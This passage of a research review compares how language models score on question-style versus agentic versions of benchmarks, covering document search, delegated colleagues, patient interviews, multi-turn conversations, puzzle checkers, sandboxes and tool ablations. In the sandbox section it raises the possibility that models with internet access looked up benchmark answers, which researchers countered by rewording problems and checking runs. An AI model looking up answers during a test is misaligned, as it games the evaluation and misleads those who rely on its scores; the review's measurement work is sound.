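GSM-Agent changes the prompt, the tools and the number of steps as well as hiding the facts. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, changed only the files the agent had to look through and kept the task, the agent and its settings fixed. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events in its history, such as assessing a product's shelf life. In one condition, the agent had every file an employee in the relevant job could open (775 files for half of the tasks). In the other, it had only the files one of the experts had picked for the task, typically nine. Even with nine files, the agent has to read them and produce a finished document, so neither condition is a question version.

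Over 192 runs with three agents, the pass rate on the experts' criteria was 68.0% with all the files and 76.7% with the selected ones. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 15.6 points, which is wide because there were only eight tasks. The agents read enough evidence to satisfy a criterion 72.8% of the time with all the files and 90.4% with the selected ones. Once they had read it, they passed about equally often in the two conditions (84.2% and 82.7%).

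By a rough calculation, the difference in searching is large enough to explain the whole difference in scores. With all the files, the agents passed 84.2% of the criteria whose evidence they had read and 23.2% of those whose evidence they had not. If they had found the evidence 90.4% of the time, they would have passed 0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2%, or about 78%, which is slightly more than they passed with the selected files. This assumes that the evidence they missed would have been as easy to use as the evidence they found.

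It works less well for individual agents. With selected files, Claude Opus 5's pass rate rose by about 6 points to 85.8%, Grok 4.6's by 13 points to 78.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7 points to 66.7%. The ranking stayed the same, but Opus's lead over Grok shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian infer that much of that lead comes from being better at finding evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol improved the most at finding evidence, by 22 points, but its pass rate rose by only 7, so finding evidence can't have been its only difficulty.

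Experts also disagree about which files are relevant. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average. On one task, both selections lowered the score, perhaps because the experts had left out records that the agents needed to interpret the evidence. Anyone who writes a question version of a task makes the same kind of selection, so the size of a framing effect depends partly on who writes the question.

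### Working through other people

In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) withheld authority as well as information. They used 18 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated retail customers, such as returning an item or changing an address. The experiment varies only the route to the shop's database. The agent always has to question the customer, and success always requires the database to end in the right state.

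In one condition, the agent has direct access to all 15 tools. In another, it has none and must ask a simulated colleague, who has all of them and handles every request. In the last, six colleagues each have some of the tools. The agent knows their names but not their jobs, and a colleague who receives a request outside their area declines it without suggesting anyone else.

Hsu and Lu ran four OpenAI models three times on each task, both in each condition and in the original τ-bench, for 864 trials in total. The pass rates here are averages of the scores they report for each task.

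| Model | Direct access | One colleague | Six colleagues | Loss from one to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 75.9% | 13.0% | 63.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 70.4% | 40.7% | 29.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.6% | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6% | 75.9% | 64.8% | 11.1 points |

With direct access or one colleague, none of the six pairs of models differed by more than chance could explain. With six colleagues, every pair did except GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A test can therefore make four models look interchangeable when one of them would be nearly useless in an organization that divides permissions among many people. The models may also differ in the easier conditions, because 18 tasks are too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 20 points. For the same reason, GPT-5.2's first place with direct access is only weak evidence that it is better than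 the others in that condition.

The losses of the two newest models could be due to chance. After seeing the data, Hsu and Lu added an analysis comparing the losses with each other. Three differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, all between GPT-5.2 and a newer model. The experiment is good evidence of a framing-by-model interaction for GPT-5.2 and weak evidence of one among the others.

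It is harder to say what GPT-5.2 does badly because, as Hsu and Lu caution, going from one colleague to six changes several things at once. The agent has more people to choose from and no description of their jobs, the colleagues are specialists who refuse some requests and never refer the agent elsewhere, and more language models take part. In a real company, someone would probably tell the agent whom to ask instead.

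The colleagues may also have been at fault. In 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the agent approached the right person for something it needed, didn't get it, and never attempted a change. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, played both the customers and the colleagues. The records don't show whether the agent asked badly or the colleague answered badly.

### Interviewing a patient

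Medical researchers can distinguish bad questions from bad reasoning by having one model diagnose from another model's interview. Medical exams usually present a vignette, a summary that already contains the patient's history and test results. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It builds on earlier work such as CRAFT-MD, which compared diagnoses from vignettes with diagnoses from simulated conversations, and AgentClinic, which built simulated clinics.

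In the interview version, the model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks. It can also order tests, and the results come from the published case. It must give a diagnosis within 50 turns. In the question version, it receives everything the patient could have said and all the test results in one prompt. A diagnosis counts as a success if it is correct or partly correct, for example if it names the right category of disease.

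| Model | Full case in the prompt | Own interview | Loss | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 points | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 points | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 points | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 points | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 points | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 points | 45.9% |
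| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 points | 44.9% |

GPT-6 Luna ranks first at diagnosis when it has the full case but third when it has to interview the patient. With 1,000 cases, this change is unlikely to be due to luck. Luna's loss is also larger than GLM's when measured in odds instead of percentages, since Luna's odds of success fell to 17% of their original value and GLM's fell to 30%.

For the last column, Ravenda and colleagues removed the diagnosis from each of GLM's interviews and asked the other models to supply one. Every model scored higher with GLM's interviews than with its own. Llama 4 Scout doubled its score, recovering 24 of the 34 points it had lost, so most of its loss came from the questions it asked and the tests it ordered. Luna did about as well as GLM from the same interviews, which suggests that GLM's advantage in the interview version comes from gathering evidence.

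Ravenda and colleagues conclude that most of the loss arises in gathering evidence. Their results support this well for the weakest models but less well for Luna, which recovered only 9 of its 36.5 points. As they suggest, GLM may have missed evidence that Luna could have used, but a long interview may also be harder to reason from than an organized case file, even when it contains the same facts. Giving the models a transcript that included all the evidence would have distinguished these explanations. The turn limit could also matter, because Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns and might have done better with more.

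Full case files also contain clues from hindsight. Doctors order a biopsy when they already suspect something, so the presence of a result is itself a clue. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) tested six interactive agents on 1,053 cases and found that they diagnosed more accurately from a benchmark's case summary than from a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. The 95% interval for the average advantage was 5.6 to 8.8 points. Some of the loss in a medical conversion may therefore come from removing clues that no interviewer would have had at the start.

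### Receiving the facts one at a time

A model can lose accuracy even when it doesn't have to search for information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided single prompts into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few turns, the user mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model has no tools, and the user eventually supplies every fact unless the model solves the problem sooner.

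Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original prompts, even though models in the conversations could attempt an answer at every turn and succeeded as soon as one was right. Most of the decline came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same problem more than doubled. An evaluator who runs each item once could easily mistake this inconsistency for a lack of ability.

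Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep relying on those answers after the real facts arrive. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four of the tasks when the facts arrived gradually. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised this to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when the same list was the entire prompt. The earlier conversation must have lowered the score, since the final message contained every fact. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation, because deleting the model's previous replies recovered part of the loss. The same problem might explain why Kimi K2 gained so little from finding more documents, and why Luna did so much worse with GLM's interviews than with the full case.

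Researchers disagree about whether to call this a lack of capability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it is a breakdown between user and model, and they reduce it by having another component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovers 75–100% of the loss by training models on such conversations. Both results suggest that the models already had most of the problem-solving skill they needed, but users without either fix will still get the worse answers.

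Most of the models that Laban and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where the user also changes requirements during the conversation, models such as DeepSeek V3.2 lost up to about 30% of their single-turn accuracy.

### Telling a missing fact from a change of wording

Dividing a prompt into pieces also rewords it, so Laban and colleagues tested the effect of rewording alone by putting all the reworded pieces into one prompt as a list. The models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording explains only a small part of the 39% loss. The smallest models lost more, keeping between 86% and 92% of their original scores, which resembles Hu and Frank's finding that additional demands hurt small models most.

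GSM-Agent and *Hx2Dx* lack an equivalent control, so their losses aren't evidence that a model is sensitive to agentic wording. An evaluator could test for that sensitivity by putting all the facts in the agent's prompt and keeping its instructions, tools and loop the same. If the score then matched that of the question version, the loss would come from having to obtain the facts, not from the wording or the loop.

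Having to obtain facts is a legitimate part of a test's difficulty. An agent that hasn't found the price of the apples can't work out the bill, however clearly the prompt describes its goal. Whether that failure should count against the model depends on the job. A hospital that wants a model to take patients' histories should go by the interview scores, where GLM does better, while one that will always supply a complete file has more reason to choose Luna.

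## Experiments that add feedback and tools

An agentic version can also give a model help that the question version lacks, such as a program that checks its moves or does its arithmetic. Scores often rise with this help, but the gains vary widely between models, and some models do worse.

### Logic puzzles with a rule checker

Pencil puzzles are logic puzzles on a grid, such as sudoku. In norinori, for example, the solver shades two cells in every region so that each shaded cell touches exactly one other shaded cell. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, each with a single solution. In the question version, the model receives the rules, a worked example and the board as text, and must reply with a complete list of moves.

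In the agentic version, the model sees the board after each move or group of moves and can call a checker that reports broken rules. In norinori, for example, the checker might report that a shaded cell has no shaded neighbour. The model can also clear the board and start again. If it stops too soon, the program prompts it to continue until it solves the puzzle, formally gives up or reaches 5,000 moves. This is much more forgiving than the belief tasks, where an agent that submitted too early failed.

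Waugh reports three comparisons in which a model attempted the same puzzles in both versions.

| Model | Puzzles | Question pass rate | Agentic pass rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% | 35.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% | 4.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 30 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 points |

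GPT-5.2 solved 30 more puzzles as an agent (47 instead of 17), far more than chance would produce. Opus with extended thinking solved only four more, a gain that could easily disappear in a rerun. The two models scored almost the same across all 300 questions, at 27.0% and 27.3%, so those scores didn't predict the gap of more than 20 points between them as agents.

Waugh's headline table gives different gains because it compares scores on different sets of puzzles. The question scores come from all 300 puzzles. The agentic scores come from 84 puzzles for the three strongest models, and from 30 puzzles of only four kinds for the other models. In this table, GPT-5.2 gains 29.0 points instead of 35.7. The older GPT-5 seems to fall from 6.0% to 3.3%, but the 3.3% is one solved puzzle out of 30. Waugh warns in an appendix that the two columns are not comparable.

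### Timeouts and unequal computation

These scores count requests that timed out or crashed as failures. On the 300 questions, GPT-5.2 had 132 such failures (44%) and Opus with extended thinking had 11 (4%). On the 84 agentic puzzles, GPT-5.2 had 29 (35%) and Opus had 33 (39%). Technical failures therefore lowered GPT-5.2's score in both versions but Opus's mainly in the agentic one, which makes GPT-5.2's gain look larger by comparison.

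GPT-5.2 and Opus may never have been level. Of the questions they answered, GPT-5.2 solved 48% and Opus 28%. Leaving out the failed requests probably overcorrects, since those requests all ran for at least an hour and may have involved the hardest puzzles. GPT-5.2 leads as an agent whether or not the failures count, but it isn't clear whether it overtook Opus or was already ahead.

A cleaner comparison uses the same two models with their extra reasoning turned off. Each solved one question out of 300. On the same 30 agentic puzzles, Opus 4.6 solved nine and GPT-5.2 solved none, a split that chance would produce about one time in 500. Opus 4.6 lost 20 attempts to technical failures and GPT-5.2 lost none, so those failures can't explain the gap. Opus 4.5, the previous version, also solved one question in 300, but only one agentic puzzle in 30. The question test alone would have shown no progress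 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The agents also used far more computation. For Opus without extended thinking, each question cost about 5 cents, while each agentic attempt cost $10.89. Extended thinking alone raised Opus's question score from 0.3% to 27.3%, so much of the agentic version's benefit may have come from letting the model think between moves. GPT-5.2 without reasoning cost only 61 cents per agentic attempt, so it may have done badly partly because it stopped sooner.

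At its highest effort, GPT-5.2 cost 2.6 times as much per attempt when run as an agent. By the earlier retry arithmetic, 2.6 independent attempts with a perfect checker would raise a 20.2% success rate to about 44%, so extra attempts could account for a large part of the gain.

### A computer for tasks outside software

Coding agents routinely work on a computer. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a computer also helps with tasks other than coding. In the question version, seven models answered directly. In the agentic version, each model could run commands and edit files for up to 100 turns in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with internet access. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with the sandbox.

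| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
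| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 cases. Cheng and colleagues describe the strong models' gains as consistent across all the domains, but this overstates the result, since only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained in every one. MiniMax-M2 scored highest of the seven models at following instructions when it answered directly (73.0%), but fell to fifth when it had the computer. In maths, Qwen3-4B was 20 points ahead of Qwen3-Coder without the computer and 9 points behind with it, although that test has only 30 different problems.

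A computer could clearly help with some of these tasks. One task was to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. A model with the sandbox wrote a program that counted characters and tried combinations of phrases until it found 363 candidates. In chemistry, a model downloaded software that converts the names of compounds into molecular structures. There are fewer ways to use a computer on medical exam questions, and the strong models took the fewest turns on them. The sandbox was online, so a model might have looked up the answers. Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems to prevent this and checked a sample of the runs by hand.

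More reasoning can't explain every gain. Kimi K2 scored 4.2 points higher in maths with the computer while using about 40% fewer tokens. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3.2 used six times as many tokens and gained only 1.1 points.

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, averaged 23.7 turns per task, compared with 12.6 for the others, but worked with files on only 3% of those turns, compared with 21%. Cheng and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning in the sandbox, on general reading tasks with the documents stored as files. Its maths score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% with the computer and from 46.0% to 51.0% without it. After training, it did better with the computer than without it in all six domains. Its original losses with the computer therefore came largely from using it poorly.

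This result is also relevant to why GPT-5 did so well at the belief tasks. Slater and colleagues suggested that training models as agents might improve their agentic scores in particular, and for Qwen3-4B it did. The same training changed Qwen3-Coder's scores much less, perhaps because Qwen3-Coder was already good at using a computer.

Cheng and colleagues ran another test that comes close to the control GSM-Agent lacked. For the long-document questions, they put the documents in the agent's prompt and left the tools in place. GPT-5 scored 66.3%, the same as without tools, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.5% without tools to 11.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 60.8% to 16.8%. A length limit is a likelier cause of these drops than extreme sensitivity to agentic framing, because the documents averaged about 100,000 tokens and the whole run could contain only 131,072.

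### The dispute over text-only puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, started a public argument about what a model's failure without tools means. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

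The models had to write out every move and could not run code. They could solve small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached that size, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

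Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was at fault. Some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their talent agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, this is impossible for more than five pairs, but the models scored zero for failing to do it. Long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi also reached the output limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the programs were nearly always right, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models never ran the program or saw its output, so this test changed the answer format without making the models agents.

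*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) argues that the models could reason but had no means of acting, and calls this difference an "agentic gap". Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle and one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o, an older model without built-in reasoning, also solved the five-pair puzzle with Python but failed with 20. Both models began the larger puzzle with a bad plan, but o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed and chose another. These results come from a few individual conversations, so they show that a model can recover this way but not how often it does.

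In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles but defended their conclusion. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, they typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255, long before they could have reached the output limit. Lawsen had conceded that accuracy collapsed well before that limit and suggested that models chose to cut long answers short, but stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move.

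Occasional slips don't fully explain the early mistakes either. If half of all attempts went wrong by move 40 and every move had the same chance of error, about four in ten attempts would fail the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

Shojaee and colleagues also defended the ban on tools. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so running one would be weak evidence of a model's reasoning ability. They compared their test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly.

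### Rerunning the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the current position, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle did worse. They struggled with as few as four disks, often moving pieces back and forth without breaking any rules.

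On River Crossing, the critics were largely right. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, without tools. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This weakens one of Khan and colleagues' examples, because 20 pairs with a boat for four may be easier than the puzzle o4-mini failed without tools.

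Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, reran all four puzzles with and without Python. They tested two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, with one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each family, and gave each model five attempts per puzzle. Without Python, none of the models solved the Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks. When the models could write a program for an interpreter to run, all four solved every size up to 13 disks on every attempt.

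In Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, all four models failed in text with nine or more blocks. With Python, the two reasoning models succeeded in all ten attempts at each size, while the other two succeeded in three of ten. In text, those other two had succeeded in nine of ten attempts at the smallest puzzle, so having to write a program made them worse at it. The larger puzzles add little evidence about performance with Python because the results were the same at every size, as one would expect if each program works either at every size or at none.

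The other two puzzles are less informative. No model solved Checker Jumping, even with Python and only three checkers on each side. That puzzle has only 140 possible arrangements, which a simple program could search almost instantly, so the programs or the scoring probably had a common fault. Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek's reasoning model solved River Crossing with up to 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make those puzzles impossible, so that result must contain an error.

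### Did the question hide a capability, or did the tool do the work?

When a model scores higher with tools, the question version may have hidden a capability the model already had, or the tool may have done part of the task. Khan and colleagues take the first view of Apple's puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues take something like the second. Both explanations can be true of the same gain, because a task has several parts and the tool may do only one of them.

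In the Tower of Hanoi with Python, the model supplies the procedure and the interpreter carries out the moves. If the claim is that the model knows how to solve the puzzle, writing out a thousand moves is an auxiliary demand, and the text version hid what the model knew. But success with Python doesn't show that the model can carry out a thousand dependent steps without a mistake, and the text-only failure is still evidence against that claim. The Tower of Hanoi is also a common exercise for beginning programmers, so a model may remember the program without being able to devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

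The pencil puzzles are harder to classify. The checker applies rules that are already in the model's prompt, so the model could in principle work out everything the checker provides. Opus's 30-point gain is good evidence that it can use corrections to reach a solution, but not that it can find its own mistakes, because the checker finds them for it.

Not every model makes good use of tools. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) gave models in a deduction game a table that tracked the remaining possibilities, but GPT-4o-mini made wrong deductions at a similar rate with and without it. A higher score with tools also doesn't prove that their output helped, since *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that models often call image tools without using the output.

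Someone deciding whether to deploy a model with a tool doesn't need to choose between the two readings. GPT-5.2 solved 56% of the puzzles with the checker, and that is the relevant score wherever the checker will be available. Scores with tools are also the relevant ones for judging what a malicious user could do with a model, since that user will have a computer. The choice between readings matters when the tool will be missing or unreliable. Few jobs come with a program that identifies every broken rule. An agent drafting a contract, for example, will get no message when two clauses conflict.

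## Experiments that isolate one component at a time

Adding a tool to a task also adds instructions for calling it, a loop that carries out the calls, and the output that comes back. Comparing whole versions of a task or whole scaffolds can't show which of these changed the score. Researchers can find out through *ablation*, removing or replacing one component and leaving the rest unchanged. They can also stop an agent partway through a task and ask it factual questions about its situation. The answers help show whether the agent misread the situation or understood it and still chose badly.

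### Removing the tool, the call or the result

Agents that work with images can write code to crop a photo, enlarge it or calculate something from it, but the code isn't always useful. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to identify the material of a glove in a photo. The agent wrote a program that displayed the photo unchanged, and then answered. A model with no tools got the right answer on its first try.

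Guo and colleagues tested two small open models of this kind, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on 15 visual tests. They ran each agent normally and in three other conditions. In the tool-free condition, they instructed the agent in its prompt not to write code. In the format-only condition, they kept the agent's code in the record of the run but replaced its output with an empty placeholder. In the result-only condition, they kept the output and removed the code. In the last two conditions, the agent gave its final answer from the edited record. The table shows DeepEyesV2's scores on the five tests where scores differed most between conditions.

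| Test | Normal | Format only | Result only | Tool-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench (detail in photos) | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse (maths) | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| WeMath (maths) | 37.8% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 43.1% |
| DynaMath (maths) | 57.6% | 57.5% | 48.4% | 57.9% |

Removing the output lowered DeepEyesV2's score by about four points at most, while removing the code lowered it by seven to twelve. The smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's tool use was superficial. A program that sets up an equation already contains much of the solution, so the format-only condition, which keeps the code, still includes some real reasoning. The result-only condition keeps the output without the code that explains it, which may be why the agent often did worse in that condition than with no tools.

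At least one model without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools available. This count is generous because it includes a problem if either the agent itself or a separate model, trained on similar data with no tool calls, solved it without tools. In counts pooled across the individual tests, DeepEyesV2 itself solved about 85% of those problems without tools, and Thyme about 91%.

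Thyme's figure is weak evidence about tools because Thyme rarely used them. It gave 16,934 correct answers but called a tool on only 804 problems, so at least 95% of its correct answers involved no tool call. Its results are more useful for measuring how much answers vary for other reasons. Thyme called a tool on 16 of about 7,500 chart questions, yet forbidding tools changed whether its answer was right on 7% of the chart questions. Nearly all of those changes must come from the different prompt or from chance.

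DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost every problem. Compared with its tool-free answers, using tools changed 9.3% from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. Tools changed which problems it solved without raising the total, and some of those changes would probably have happened even without them.

### What the calling procedure costs

Tools can also lower a score. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this loss a "tool-use tax" and measure it by adding the parts of a tool-using agent one at a time. Their main test used GSM8K maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and the only tool was a calculator. The model first reasoned as usual, without tools. It then had to follow the function-calling format with no tool to call. Next, it ran in the real tool-use loop, but the calculator returned a dummy output. In the final condition, the calculator worked.

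| Model | Plain reasoning | Format added | Loop added, dummy calculator | Working calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% |

The differences between neighbouring columns give the effects of the format, the loop and the working calculator. For GPT-4.1 mini, they are

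−4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points

The parts add up to the overall loss of 14.1 points, whatever their causes, because the middle columns cancel out. The dummy output affects only how that loss divides between the loop and the calculator. If a useless output misleads the model, the −37.9 includes that harm and the +27.8 includes the gain from removing it.

There is better evidence that the loop itself lowers scores. In another condition, where the calculator returned the correct answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 82.2%, lower than with no tool. The two Qwen models scored slightly higher than they had without tools (89.2% and 93.4%), so their losses came mainly from trying to work out the answer with the calculator.

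The irrelevant sentences didn't cause the tax, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a problem of noisy inputs. On the unaltered problems, using the calculator lowered the three models' scores by 16 to 40 points, compared with 14 to 33 points overall. A more likely cause is that these models didn't need a calculator. Plain reasoning was enough for 90% to 95% of the problems they solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy. On HotpotQA, a test of factual questions with tools for searching passages, the total loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

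Much of the tax on Qwen3-4B came from stopping too early. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot premature answers and had the program prompt the model to continue. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, but Qwen3-32B gained less than four points and GPT-4.1 mini almost nothing. Qwen3-4B also did worse at maths with a computer than without one until Cheng and colleagues trained it to use one. Developers now train newer models heavily to use tools, so the tax on these small 2025 models may be a poor guide to the tax on newer ones.

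### Changing only the wording

A user's phrasing can matter even when the tools and the loop stay the same. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to an email assistant and checked that the meaning, names and numbers stayed the same. For example, "Delete Ana's last email" might become a hint such as "I don't really need Ana's last email any more." They tested questions that the assistant answers from retrieved emails (EnronQA) and tasks that it carries out with tools (ToolTalk and WorkBench). The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the original wording and the change in points for each kind of rewording.

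| Wording | EnronQA (questions) | ToolTalk (actions) | WorkBench (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |

Indirect wording lowered all three scores, and formal wording significantly lowered only the two action scores. The changes for direct and casual wording were small enough to be due to chance.

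Chen and colleagues warn against comparing points across the tests, so the results don't establish that acting makes models more sensitive to wording. A ToolTalk conversation fails if the agent omits a single required call, while an EnronQA question needs only one answer. The tests also have no request that appears both as a question and as an action. Rewording can itself hurt performance on ToolTalk, where just making the requests more concise lowered scores by 9 points.

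The agents mostly failed by doing too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls they made fell by 11.3 points with indirect wording and 10.3 points with formal wording, while the rate of wrong actions didn't change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the model called no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase nearly equal to the drop in its score. For indirect requests, some of this inaction may be good judgement, since an assistant that won't delete an email based on a hint may just be careful.

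The effect also differs between models. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score on ToolTalk by 16.7 points but Kimi K2.6's by only 3.5, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

### Asking about the state in which the model must act

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing how the model's decision went wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied single decisions in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* by freezing agents' runs at 19,663 points, most of them in text games about household chores, cooking and moving between rooms. At each point, they gave a model the goal, the history and every permitted action, and asked it to choose one. They also asked it factual questions about the same history, such as where the agent was, what it was holding and whether its last action had worked. The model answered each question separately, so no answer could help with another.

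This is a closer match than in the belief tasks, where the questions were about a finished story.

Li and colleagues tested 17 fast systems, which pick from a list of options in a single pass without writing anything. These systems are cheap to run, but when one chooses wrongly, there is no reasoning to inspect. Li and colleagues compared them with GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers. Each decision has one of four outcomes, shown here for GPT-6.1, JEV (a commercial fast system), and Gemma 4 31B (the most accurate of the fast systems).

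| Outcome | JEV | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact right, action right | 66.0% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Every fact right, action wrong | 17.3% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| Some fact wrong, action right | 10.4% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Some fact wrong, action wrong | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

Researchers call it a *knowing-doing gap* when a model answers questions about a situation correctly but acts wrongly in it. Such cases make up 73% of JEV's errors (17.3 of 23.7 points). Across the six most accurate systems, the share ranges from 73% to 85%, with GPT-6.1 the highest. Among the fast systems, it is between 73% and 81% for the best five and 58% for the sixth.

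JEV chose wrongly less often when it had read the state correctly (21% of those states) than when it had misread it (38%). It got every fact right in 83% of the states, so if reading and acting were unrelated, about 83% of its errors would come after a correct reading. The actual figure is 73%. The share of errors that follow a correct reading tends to rise with accuracy, partly because a model that rarely misreads anything will make most of its remaining errors after reading correctly.

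Li and colleagues replayed the choices in the three games that had been scored as wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read the state correctly. The chosen action was in fact optimal in 34% of these cases in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third. But the fast systems' errors were at least partly systematic. The 14 systems that were right more than half the time all read the same 141 states correctly and then chose wrongly. If their errors had been independent, there would have been no such states.

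### When the answers settle the action

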